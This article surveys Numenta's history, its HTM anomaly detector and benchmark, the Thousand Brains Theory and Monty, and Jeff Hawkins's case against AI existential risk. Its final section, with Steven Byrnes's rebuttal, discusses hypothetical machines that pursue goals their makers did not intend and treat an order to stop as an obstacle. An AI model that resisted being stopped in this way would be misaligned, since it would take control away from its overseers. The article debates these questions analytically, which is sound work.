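# Numenta and Jeff Hawkins: brain-based AI and the case against AI existential risk

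## What is Numenta, and what became of its products?

Numenta is a company in Redwood City, California, that studies how the human brain produces intelligence and tries to build machines on the same principles. Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George founded it in 2005. It focuses on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which Hawkins calls the organ of intelligence. For much of its history the company worked outside deep learning, the dominant form of AI, in which engineers train many-layered networks by adjusting all their weights to reduce error.

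Hawkins is also known for arguing, in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, that intelligent machines do not pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He based that argument on Numenta's theory of the brain, so it matters how well the machines the company built on its theories have worked.

### Hawkins before Numenta

Hawkins trained as an electrical engineer at Cornell and became known for his work on handheld computers. According to *Jeff Hawkins*, the Computer History Museum's profile of him as a 2026 Fellow, he developed the GRiDPad, an early tablet, at GRiD Systems and founded Palm Computing in 1992. Palm's PalmPilot, a pocket organiser with a stylus, was the first handheld computer to sell widely. He then started Handspring with Dubinsky and Ed Colligan, two colleagues from Palm. Handspring made the Treo, a forerunner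 of the modern smartphone.

His interest in the brain predates his business career. In 2002 he set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, a nonprofit to study how the neocortex processes information, which is now part of the University of California, Berkeley. At the institute, he worked out the theory in *On Intelligence*, his 2004 book with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, according to STVP's *Jeff Hawkins*, a short biography from Stanford's entrepreneurship centre.

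In the book, Hawkins claimed that the neocortex works by remembering sequences and predicting what comes next. Someone who knows a tune expects each note before it sounds, and so notices a wrong one at once. Hawkins held that we make such predictions constantly and with every sense, mostly without being aware of it. Regions of the neocortex form a hierarchy, and each region predicts the sequences of patterns that reach it.

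### The first software

Numenta opened in March 2005, at first in Menlo Park. Singer (2005) reported in *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain* that Dubinsky became chief executive, the post she had held at Palm and Handspring, while Hawkins kept his job as chief technology officer of palmOne. George, a doctoral student at Stanford, became principal engineer. He had worked with Hawkins since 2003 on a mathematical and software version of the theory, according to Vision Systems Design's *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* (2005). The founders, board members and close associates funded the company.

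The founders planned to supply software tools and support and to license their intellectual property, rather than write applications themselves. Dubinsky warned that commercial products might take several years. The problems Hawkins had in mind were general machine vision, language understanding and robotics, and deep learning has since produced the leading systems in all three.

The technology was Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), a family of algorithms that learn sequences and predict what comes next. The original version was a hierarchy of memory modules, each of which stored and recalled sequences of patterns. Numenta published a "research release" of its software, the Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing (NuPIC), in March 2007 (dmodha, 2007, *“Research Release” of Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing*). The company later made the code open source. By 2015 it was under the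 AGPL, a licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Numenta now lists the software as an archive on its code-hosting page, under the name "nupic-legacy".

George left in 2010 to found Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. Vicarious also took inspiration from the brain for its methods and eventually sold robotics. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022. HTM had a few commercial uses. Grok used it to monitor computer servers for faults, and the firm Cortical.io drew on it for language processing.

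Deep-learning researchers were unimpressed. In May 2014 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, answered questions from the public on Reddit, and FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects his remarks on Numenta. He granted that "Jeff Hawkins has the right intuition and the right philosophy", and thought several people in the field had shared the ideas of hierarchy and prediction over time for decades. But he thought Hawkins and George had greatly underestimated how hard it was to turn those ideas into working systems. As far as he knew, HTM had come nowhere near the best results on any serious task, and he attributed its publicity to Hawkins's fame in Silicon Valley. He also asked what objective function, if any, the algorithm minimised. He advised asking anyone who claimed to have built a brain-like AI for its error rate on MNIST or ImageNet, then the standard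 tests for recognising handwritten digits and photographs.

Numenta never made its name on those tests. It found a different one.

### How an HTM detector raises an alarm

HTM's best results came in anomaly detection, which means noticing when a stream of readings departs from its past behaviour. This suits a program that learns sequences, because some anomalies lie in the order of the readings rather than their size. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, by Ahmad and Purdy of Numenta (2016), gives an example from a live product that monitored share trading. A single spike in the trading volume of Facebook shares was ordinary, but two in a row were very unusual, and the detector flagged the second.

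The calculation has two stages. At each reading the HTM network produces two long strings of bits. One encodes the current reading, with only a small fraction of the bits switched on; the other marks the bits that the network expects to be on at the next reading. When that reading arrives, the program measures the overlap:

raw score = 1 − (active bits that the network predicted ÷ all active bits)

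If the new reading switches on 40 bits and the network had predicted 30 of them, the raw score is 0.25. A perfect prediction gives 0 and a complete failure gives 1. When the earlier readings could continue in several ways, the network predicts all of them together, and the score is 0 if any one of them occurs.

An alarm tied to the raw score would go off far too often. The response time of a busy website jumps about at random, and every jump produces a prediction error. The second stage therefore compares recent errors with the usual level of error for that stream. The program keeps the last 8,000 raw scores and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It also takes the mean m of the latest 10 scores, and then calculates

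L = 1 − Q((m − μ) ÷ σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The alarm sounds when L reaches 0.99999, which happens when the recent average error is about 4.3 standard deviations above normal. One spike in a noisy stream barely moves L, while a run of them does. And because the network never stops learning, the errors die away once a changed pattern becomes routine.

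Ahmad and Purdy admit that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. They also point out that the second stage does not depend on HTM and would work with any model that outputs an anomaly score.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Numenta built its own test for comparing anomaly detectors, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), which Lavin and Ahmad (2015) introduced in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. It has 58 files containing about 365,000 readings. Most files are real records from sources such as servers, industrial machines and social media; some are artificial, and a few contain no anomalies. People labelled the anomalies by hand, following written rules.

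NAB's scoring rewards early detection. NAB places a window around each labelled anomaly, and the windows in a file together cover a tenth of its length. Only the earliest detection in a window counts, and its score falls along an S-shaped curve from nearly one point at the window's start to zero at its end. False alarms and missed windows lose points, at rates that depend on which of three "application profiles" the user picks. NAB then rescales the total so that a detector that never sounds an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

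In the first results HTM scored 64.7, against 47.1 for a detector from Twitter and 35.7 for Skyline, a program from the online shop Etsy. Random guessing scored 16.8 rather than zero because NAB gives each detector the alarm threshold that maximises its score on the test data, which raises every detector's score somewhat. In one striking success, HTM was the only detector to catch a subtle change in a large industrial machine's temperature record that preceded a catastrophic breakdown.

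The best evidence on how much the neuroscience contributed comes from an independent developer who liked HTM and had written a version of it. fxai's *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016) welcomed NAB as the first case its author had seen of HTM doing something useful, and doing it better than the alternatives. HTM's distinctive feature is its memory for long sequences, which lets it make different predictions from the same reading depending on what came before. The developer tested a simpler model that predicted from the current step alone and treated the errors differently. It scored 64.6, almost level with Numenta's 65.3 at the time. When the developer restored the capacity for longer context, the score went down.

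| Detector | Standard score | Score when false alarms cost more | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM, both stages | 65.3 | 58.6 | Ahmad and Purdy |
| Simpler model without long sequences | 64.6 | 58.8 | fxai |
| HTM, raw score only | 52.5 | 41.1 | fxai |
| Twitter | 47.1 | 33.6 | Ahmad and Purdy |
| Etsy Skyline | 35.7 | 27.1 | Ahmad and Purdy |
| Random | 11.0 | 1.2 | Ahmad and Purdy |

The statistical second stage, which is not based on the brain, accounts for almost 13 of HTM's 65 points. Without it, the network still outscores Twitter's detector, but by much less. The developer acknowledged that the new code might have subtle faults, but knew of no real-world problem where HTM's longer memory had been shown to help.

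Wu and Keogh (2020), two computer scientists at the University of California, Riverside, made a broader criticism in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. They examined the popular test sets from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and others, and advised researchers to abandon them all. They argued that many of the problems were trivial, meaning that one line of code with basic operations could solve them. They praised the variety of Numenta's data but said that most of its examples could also be solved this way.

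They also doubted the labels. One NAB file records demand for taxis in New York from July 2014 to January 2015 and has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. They concluded that the marathon anomaly was really caused by the end of daylight-saving time, which fell on the same day. They counted at least seven more events that equally deserved labels, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found those events but missed the official five would score badly on NAB even if it worked well. They also thought the scoring rule was very hard to interpret and said that almost nobody used it.

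In a thread on Numenta's forum about the paper *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, one user made a fair reply to the charge that NAB is trivial. NAB requires a single set of parameters for all 58 files, so a line of code that solves one file proves little unless it also works on the others. Wu and Keogh did search systematically for one-line solutions and solved 316 of 367 series, but they used Yahoo's data and varied the settings from series to series. The reply does not address the problem with the labels. Another user dismissed the paper at first, but decided that this had been too harsh after looking at the taxi data and corresponding with one of the paper's authors.

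HTM has not regained its lead in later comparisons. In *Experimental Comparison and Survey of Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Freeman, Merriman and colleagues tested HTM and eleven other methods and found that the ranking depended heavily on the scoring rule. On data with seasonal patterns, one method came eleventh of twelve by a standard measure but first by NAB's, because its detections tended to come early. They warn that NAB's reward for early detection can be large enough to hide many false alarms. Simple statistical methods did very well, and one of them, a sliding bell curve, came in the top three on both measures other than NAB's. On a later NAB scoreboard from Numenta, a detector called ARTime leads with 74.9, while an improved version of HTM scores about 70.

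HTM was a competent anomaly detector, and for a time it led a test that Numenta had designed, but detecting anomalies is far from machine vision, language and robotics.

### Language models on ordinary processors

Numenta next turned to deep networks, the technology it had once hoped to replace. Only a few cells in the neocortex are active at any moment, and its researchers applied this sparseness to deep networks. If most of the numbers in a network are zero, a processor can in principle skip the multiplications that involve them and finish sooner.

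In August 2023, eighteen years after its founding, Numenta was describing itself as a longtime research company about to bring its "first commercial products to market", although HTM had already been used commercially. The product released that September reused the name NuPIC but had nothing to do with the old HTM code. It was a platform for running large language models, the kind of deep network behind ChatGPT, on ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of the scarce and costly graphics chips (GPUs) that most firms use. Customers could run it on their own machines and keep their data in-house. An early user was Gallium Studios, a games company co-founded by Will Wright, the creator of *The Sims*.

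Numenta advertised that NuPIC, running on Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, had up to 35 times the throughput of an Nvidia A100 GPU. It also claimed improvements of 10 to 100 times over "other standard CPUs". These are the company's own figures, and it did not name the language model or workload behind them in the announcement. The comparison with other CPUs is especially hard to interpret because part of the gain may come from Intel's newer chip rather than Numenta's software. NuPIC 2.0 came out in May 2024.

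By this time Subutai Ahmad, a co-author of both anomaly-detection papers, was chief executive. Dubinsky chaired the board until 2024.

### The Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins was still pursuing a different kind of AI. Numenta had been developing software based on his newer account of the neocortex, the Thousand Brains Theory, which holds that thousands of small patches of the neocortex each learn models of whole objects through movement. In June 2024, Quach (2024) reported in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard* that the Gates Foundation had given the company $2.7 million for this work. Bill Gates had reviewed Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* in 2021. Hawkins said the foundation had approached Numenta because it saw limits in current AI and thought that systems that learn by sensing and moving could help with global health. Quach reported that the rest of Numenta's income came from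 working with Intel and other partners to sell machine-learning services to businesses.

The company published the code in November 2024 under the MIT licence. The licence lets anyone use the code for almost any purpose, including commercial ones, so the company can do little about misuse except watch for it. In *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*, Nellis asked about misuse, given that the Chinese military had used AI models that Meta had made public. Ahmad replied that the technology was "still early" and that Numenta would watch closely how people used it.

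In January 2025 Numenta moved the work into an independent nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, with seven full-time employees besides its executive director, Viviane Clay. Numenta also pledged not to enforce its relevant patents against the nonprofit or anyone else who takes the same approach. Hawkins said Numenta would use its neuroscience to improve deep learning, while the nonprofit built "an entirely new form of AI". He became a research adviser and board member at the nonprofit and kept his seat on Numenta's board. The Computer History Museum's profile lists him as the project's leader and places the project at Numenta, but the company's own announcement is the more reliable source on both points.

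Numenta's own activities in 2026 are less clear. The most recent company statement of direction that is easy to find is a January 2025 announcement, which lists no sales figures or customers for the language-model business.

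## How does Hawkins think the brain works, and how well do machines built that way perform?

Hawkins thinks the brain is reliable partly because so few neurons in the neocortex are active at once. In a sparse distributed representation, a small fraction of a large number of cells is active, and the meaning depends on which ones. The strings of bits in Numenta's HTM anomaly detector were sparse distributed representations.

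A neuron can recognise such a pattern without a connection to every cell in it. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, calculated how small a sample will do. Suppose that a of n cells are active, and that a neuron has connections, called synapses, to s of the n cells. It responds when at least θ of those s cells are active together. The probability that a random, unrelated pattern sets it off by accident is

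P = Σ C(s, b) · C(n − s, a − b) ÷ C(n, a), summed over b from θ to s

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The denominator counts every possible pattern of a active cells. The numerator counts the patterns that happen to include θ or more of the neuron's sample.

Suppose a neuron samples 20 of 2,000 cells and responds when at least 10 of them are active. A random pattern of 40 active cells would activate 0.4 of the sampled cells on average, and the chance of it activating ten or more is about 4.9 × 10⁻¹³, or one in two trillion. Yet the neuron still recognises the right pattern when half of its sampled cells fail to fire. False matches are this rare only because so few cells are active. If 400 of the 2,000 cells were active, the same neuron would respond wrongly to about one random pattern in 400. The total number of cells also matters, and the tables in *Properties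 of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015) show that it is hard to keep false matches rare with only 64 cells.

The formula assumes that patterns are random, but real inputs often resemble each other, and similar patterns are easier to confuse. Thresholds of 8 to 20 synapses work well in the formula, and that range fits the biology. Experimenters have found that this many neighbouring synapses, active at almost the same moment, produce a strong local signal in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input.

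### A neuron that predicts its own firing

The artificial neurons in most deep networks are much simpler than real ones. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the neocortex, has thousands of synapses, and most are so far from the cell body that a single synapse has almost no effect on it.

In the model Hawkins and Ahmad (2016) proposed in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, synapses near the cell body make the neuron fire. A cluster of active synapses on a distant dendrite raises the neuron's voltage, but usually not enough to make it fire. Hawkins and Ahmad interpret this raised voltage as a prediction that the neuron will soon be active. With 6,000 synapses and 20 for each pattern, a neuron could recognise about 300 patterns.

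When the expected input arrives, a half-ready neuron fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and suppresses them. Suppose a network has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. Each letter activates certain groups of cells. If C arrives unexpectedly, every cell in its groups fires. If C follows A and B, only the half-ready cells in those groups fire, and they are not the same cells that fire when C follows X and B. The network therefore represents C in two different ways, so it can predict D after ABC and Y after XBC.

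This long-sequence memory did not improve the score in an independent developer's test of anomaly detection. HTM's learning rules also only partly match known biology. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* rebuilt the memory with more realistic neurons and learning rules, and the new version still made predictions that depended on context.

### A finger on a mug

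Sequence memory is not enough for touch or vision. If a finger goes round a mug in the opposite direction, the sensations come in a different order, but the mug is the same. *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?* (Hawkins, 2017) proposed that sensory regions also process the location of each feature relative to the object.

That proposal became central to the Thousand Brains Theory. The theory also builds on neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's suggestion that mammalian intelligence comes from many copies of one general unit, the cortical column. A column is a patch of neocortex roughly 0.3 to 0.6 mm across. Hawkins holds that every column learns models of whole objects through movement, storing an object's features at locations in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object.

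Suppose a column receives input from one fingertip. The finger touches a thin curved edge, which could be the rim of a mug or a bowl, then moves down and to one side. The column uses signals about the movement to update its estimate of where the finger would be on each object, much as a navigator works out a ship's position from its speed and heading. If the finger then touches a handle, the column can rule out the bowl.

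In the theory, cells in layer 4 of the column represent the feature, and cells in layer 6 represent its location. Cells in layer 3 represent the object, so their activity stays constant while the finger moves. The location cells would resemble grid cells, which track an animal's position in its surroundings. Neuroscientists first found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, another part of the brain.

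Several fingers can identify the mug faster, sometimes in a single grasp. Each fingertip's column has its own set of candidates, and long-range connections between the columns strengthen the candidates that fit all the evidence. Hawkins calls this voting. These connections can also link vision with touch, because columns for both senses have models of the mug.

### The 2026 revision

The original theory did not explain how the brain copes with tilted objects or with objects made of other objects. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025; revised August 2026) proposes answers to both problems.

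People can read with their heads tilted by 20 degrees, even though the letters fall on the retina at an unfamiliar angle. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the neocortex, rotates the image back. They propose that each relay cell in the thalamus has several possible inputs and passes on one at a time, selected by feedback from the column, whereas the classical view gives each relay cell only one input. When many relay cells switch inputs together, the whole pattern would rotate. The thalamus would rotate signals about movement in the same way.

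In Hawkins's theory, when the brain learns a mug with a logo on it, a column in each of two neighbouring regions attends to the same spot. The lower column represents the logo and the higher one the mug. As the eyes move, connections between the columns link each location on the logo to a location on the mug. A single position, angle and size would not describe the whole logo, because it can bend in the middle. The brain can learn the combination quickly because it already has models of the mug and the logo.

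The thalamus proposal can be tested on border-ownership cells, which are found in the earliest visual areas of the neocortex and respond to an edge only at certain places on an object. Hawkins and colleagues predict that such a cell will keep firing when a familiar object turns, even though the edge now lies at a different angle on the retina. With a plain striped pattern and no object, the cell should stop firing. They cite partial support from a 2021 experiment by Franken and Reynolds, but that experiment used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn, so it can't settle the question.

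A participant in a forum thread on the paper, the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/07* (2025), also questioned how the brain keeps track of where an object is relative to the rest of the scene if the thalamus rotates the signals from that object to fit its model.

### Does the neocortex have columns like these?

Some of the anatomy supports Hawkins's theory. The neocortex has a layered structure throughout. As far as anatomists know, every column sends output to parts of the brain that control movement, even columns in visual areas. Direct connections also join the primary areas for vision, hearing and touch. Hawkins and colleagues argue that these connections would be puzzling if primary areas detected only simple features, since seeing an edge does little to predict what a person will hear. On their view, the connections make more sense if the areas represent whole objects, because they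 could then help the areas settle on the same object.

Most neuroscientists see the early areas differently. In their view, as *Brain-AI convergence* describes it, the primary visual cortex detects local edges and higher areas extract abstract features such as faces. Researchers have decoded complex objects from activity in low-level areas, but they often attribute this to feedback from higher ones. Hawkins and colleagues reply that border-ownership signals appear too quickly for feedback alone to produce them.

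According to *The irreplaceable role of sleep in building long-term memories*, columns share a core circuit but vary from place to place in their cell types, layer thickness and the stimuli their cells respond to. Hawkins can accept some variation, because one basic algorithm could serve different purposes in different places.

A harder problem for Hawkins is that finding the same circuit throughout the neocortex would not show what it does. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) interprets the repeated circuit as a way to compare expectation with input, with predictions flowing down the hierarchy and errors flowing up. *The neuroscience of transformers* matches the column's layers to the parts of a transformer, the type of deep network behind most language models. Hawkins's account of the thalamus also has rivals. *Pulvinar pathways as skip connections in deep neural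 networks for vision* supports the view that the pulvinar, one of the visual regions of the thalamus, is more than a passive relay, but proposes that it regulates attention and communication between areas. The best evidence for Hawkins would be cells throughout the neocortex that track locations on objects, but his 2026 paper still describes grid-like cells in layer 6 as a prediction.

Pedersen, a blogger, objects that crows and octopuses are intelligent without cortical columns. This suggests that intelligence can arise in other ways, but it is not evidence against the theory as an account of mammals.

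### How Monty recognises an object

The design might work in a machine even if Hawkins is wrong about the brain. Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's open-source software, is the first system built on the theory. Its counterparts to columns are "learning modules", which store each object as a set of points in three-dimensional space. Monty does not simulate neurons or directly use sparse codes or predictive neurons, so its results cannot confirm those parts of Hawkins's account.

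*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Monty works. During training, Monty moves a sensor over an object and receives the object's name and orientation. At each point it stores the location, the surface's orientation and other features such as colour.

To recognise an object later, Monty keeps a list of hypotheses, each with an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. Monty creates the list from its first observation by calculating, for each stored point, which rotation of the object would line up the stored surface with the sensed one. The list can therefore include orientations that Monty was not trained on.

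The sensor then moves by a vector v. For a hypothesis with rotation R, the new location on the object is

x_new = x_old + R⁻¹v

Here R⁻¹ undoes the object's rotation, which converts the movement into the object's own coordinates. Suppose the sensor starts on the rim of a mug and moves 5 cm straight down. If the mug is upright, the sensor should end up on the side of the mug. If the mug is lying down, the same movement could take the sensor across the open mouth, so the hypotheses lead to different expectations.

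Monty compares the new observation with the stored points near each expected location. A good match adds evidence. A mismatch in surface orientation takes evidence away, but a mismatch in colour does not, so an unfamiliar colour cannot rule an object out.

Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin. If none does within a maximum number of steps, such as 500, it gives its best guess. Symmetrical objects need another rule, because no amount of exploring can distinguish two rotations of a plain bowl. When several rotations of one object remain equally plausible for long enough, Monty reports them as equivalent.

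When Monty has several learning modules, they vote by exchanging hypotheses. Before sending its location estimates, each module adjusts them for the distance between the sensors. A module that has detected a mug's rim therefore supports another's hypothesis of a handle only if the rim and handle are the right distance apart. In tests, extra modules greatly reduced the number of steps and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

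Monty can also choose informative movements. If it cannot distinguish a fork from a spoon, it compares their models and moves to the place where they differ most. This policy had only a small effect in the tests, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

### The 2025 tests

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects, which it had learned from 14 rotations each. Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time.

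| Test condition | Correct identifications | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and no colour information | 73.1% | 7° |

In the hardest condition, every reading had the same blue colour. Monty still identified almost three quarters of the objects, which is good evidence that it relies mainly on shape.

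The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that process images. To make the comparison fairer, they fixed Monty's sensor in place so that it could turn but not move round the object. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. A transformer already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as efficiently as Monty but was much worse at judging their rotation. With fewer than 32 views per object, the researchers often could not find settings that helped.

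Some of Monty's advantage comes from its programmers, who built in the geometry of rotation and movement. A depth camera supplies the shape of the surface. The transformer received depth information too, but had to learn the geometry from examples. Roboticists have used related methods for years, as Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge. In 2014 Browatzki and colleagues had a robot recognise objects using a procedure like the one robots use to find their position on a map. A test against such a system would show how much the brain theory contributes, but Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty only with transformers.

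In another experiment, the systems learned the 77 objects one at a time, without revisiting earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as the number of objects grew, while the pretrained transformer largely forgot what it had learned. This is because Monty makes a separate model for each object, whereas the transformer changes weights that all its objects share. Monty's memory grows as it learns, but it still ended with only about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million.

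Monty needed about 528 million times fewer operations for training than the pretrained transformer. That figure includes all of the transformer's pretraining, which involved 90 passes through 14 million images. Pretraining happens once, and the resulting network can then be used for many other tasks. Fine-tuning on the household objects took only 25 passes through 1,078 images. Counting fine-tuning alone, Monty needed roughly 11,000 times fewer operations. This is still a large advantage, but it leaves out the pretraining that allowed the transformer to match Monty at naming objects.

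The Thousand Brains Project announced in its *Major Milestone Alert* that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more careful, and states that its main aim was not to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems.

The tests were also narrow. After training with labels, Monty saw isolated objects in a simulator, with depth information, and none of the objects moved by themselves. The amount of computation it needed for recognition compared well with the transformers' at 77 objects, but that amount grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. Leadholm and colleagues hope that future versions will merge models and reuse parts. Hawkins and colleagues said in 2026 that nobody had yet used a computer model to test their ideas about objects made of other objects.

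*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) criticises Monty for departing from the theory, which describes perception as a sequence in time. Monty does not record the order in which it senses an object's features. The paper proposes a way to preserve that order and lists three predictions about when doing so would help.

The September 2025 figures are still the fullest available for Monty. In a video outlined in the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for 2026: a larger community, a platform for others to use and more capabilities.

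### Does deep learning lack real intelligence?

In a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* titled "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", Hawkins argues, according to the summary in *Reading Notes*, that current systems will not become truly intelligent because they lack reference frames learned through a body. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) took a softer line in *The Thousand Brains Project*, calling their approach an "alternative, complementary form of AI".

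Deep learning has since spread into robotics, where Hawkins's approach should have an advantage. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that engineers now adapt networks pretrained on internet-scale data to control robots. Their examples include PaLM-E (2023), a language model that also takes input from a robot's sensors, and GR00T N1 (2025), a model for general-purpose humanoid robots.

Hawkins could be right that deep learning systems need too much data and struggle to keep learning, and Monty's results give that criticism some support. But if "real intelligence" includes the ability to act usefully in the physical world, deep learning has the stronger record so far, as Monty's published tests did not require it to move any objects.

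## Would an intelligent machine have dangerous goals of its own?

*A Thousand Brains* came out in March 2021 with a foreword by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Hawkins devoted the first part to his theory of the brain, the second to machine intelligence and the third to the future of humanity. Publishers Weekly called it a "revelatory survey", and Kirkus Reviews (2020) found it insightful for readers already immersed in neuroscience.

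In *Book review*, Steven Byrnes gives a detailed rebuttal of Hawkins's chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence. Hawkins complains in the book that people who worry about AI argue "without any understanding of what intelligence is", but this hardly applies to Byrnes, who works on how to make brain-like AI safe and accepts most of Hawkins's picture of the brain. Byrnes credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to machines with human-level abilities.

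### Hawkins's argument

The danger in question is goal misalignment, a machine's pursuit of a goal that differs from what its makers or users want. Hawkins compares it to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water when he wants it to stop. In the same way, a machine might accept a task and then treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing it. Hawkins thinks this is very unlikely, for reasons that fit into five steps:

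1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. A model has no motives. It is like a map, which can show a traveller the way to a town but cannot make anyone want to go there.
3. Human motives come from the old brain, Hawkins's name for everything outside the neocortex.
4. A machine that works like the neocortex will therefore have motives only if its designers add them on purpose.
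5. No designer would build a machine that accepts its first request and ignores all later ones.

Hawkins adds that a disobedient machine would need enough control over the world's resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. This point concerns the machine's power, so it does not support the argument about its goals.

### A map has no motives

In Hawkins's theory, the columns of the neocortex learn how the world is arranged and how it behaves, and this learning is what he means by intelligence. On Lex Fridman's podcast later in 2021, he gave the desire to live as an example of something this learning does not produce. People want to live because evolution built the desire into them. The hummingbird in his back garden also cares about its young, and nobody would attribute that to its intelligence. He thinks a machine could understand the world deeply, and could even be conscious, without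 minding being switched off, and that a smart car would not get tired of driving and decide to do something else.

There is some evidence that the neocortex is a general learner of this kind. Blind people use their visual cortex for other purposes, and people can program computers, which evolution cannot have prepared them for. Byrnes also argues, in Hawkins's favour, that if an algorithm starts from scratch, nothing in it can determine that making friends is good and a lion's attack is bad. Some other part of the brain has to determine that.

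The comparison with a map is therefore sound, but it describes only one component of a machine. Hawkins told Fridman that a complete intelligent system also needs a physical or virtual body, goals, and safeguards. The system's safety depends partly on those additions.

### Do motives come from the old brain?

Hawkins writes that a crocodile's brain is roughly equivalent to a human brain without a proper neocortex. A crocodile cares for its young and can find its way around, but has nothing close to human intelligence.

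Byrnes expects this account to annoy neuroscientists. Birds and reptiles have a structure called the pallium that is closely related to the neocortex. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence for the same number of neurons. The human cerebellum and thalamus, which Hawkins counts as old, also grew much larger than those of chimpanzees. Both contribute to thought, and Hawkins's 2026 revision of his theory gives the thalamus a role in recognising objects.

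Byrnes accepts these objections and divides the brain differently, into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system is useless to an animal at birth and becomes more useful with experience. It includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, pushes the learning system towards plans that involve food or allies and away from plans that involve falling off cliffs. Neither system is newer than the other, because very simple versions of the learning system date back to the earliest vertebrates.

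One reader of the review, who had studied neuroscience, thought even this division was too sharp. The reader pictured the brain as thousands of small loops, each running from a patch of neocortex through the basal ganglia, hindbrain and cerebellum and back, and doubted that anyone could safely separate out the neocortex's contribution. Byrnes agrees that the parts work closely together, but he still thinks the meaning of an idea such as getting out of debt lies in the connections of the neocortex, while the desire to do it lies in the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia.

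Hawkins's argument requires only that learning about the world be different from valuing things in it. Engineers could build the two as separate parts even if evolution mixed them together, so his argument doesn't depend on his being right about anatomy.

### The construction robots on Mars

Byrnes agrees that goals are separate from intelligence but draws the opposite conclusion. If a model of the world has no motives, somebody has to give every useful machine its goals, and a great deal depends on doing that well.

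Hawkins himself wants machines that would need goals. He imagines sending robots to Mars to build a habitat for people, and points out that nobody would want them to lie around in the sunlight all day. In his example of how the human brain avoids this, a hungry person's neocortex recalls two places that had food in the past. One route follows a river, and the other crosses a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so the thought of the field triggers a release of cortisol and other chemicals, steering the person away from that route.

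Byrnes turns this into a design for a robot. A learned model of the world generates plans, and a second component, which he calls the Judge, approves or rejects them. Saying that the robot "wants" something means that its Judge approves plans that lead to it.

He assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program written by people. A Judge that understood the world as well as the learned model does would need motives of its own, and the designers would face the same problem again. But a simple Judge has trouble with practical details. Suppose the robot is building a machine that makes oxygen and has no lubricant for one of the gears. The robot has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to favour the promising ideas, although its program contains nothing about lubricants.

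Byrnes solves this by having the Judge learn values backwards from the goal. At first it gives a high value only to the finished colony. When the learned model produces a plan in which an oxygen machine helps create the colony, the Judge stores a high value for the pattern of activity that represents "oxygen machine". The gear then gains value because it leads to the oxygen machine, and the lubricant because it leads to the gear. The Judge ends up with a long list of patterns and their values, but no information about what the patterns mean. Byrnes believes that the human brain has this kind of mechanism, partly in the basal ganglia.

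Nobody knows how to write a simple program that reliably recognises a good Mars colony in the activity of a learned model. The brain offers little help, because scientists do not know how it solves similar problems, such as making people care about being popular. On this account, the neocortex can work out whether a person is popular, but the value placed on popularity comes from the old brain, which understands too little of the world to detect it. Byrnes found no explanation in Hawkins's book of how the two connect, and knew of none elsewhere.

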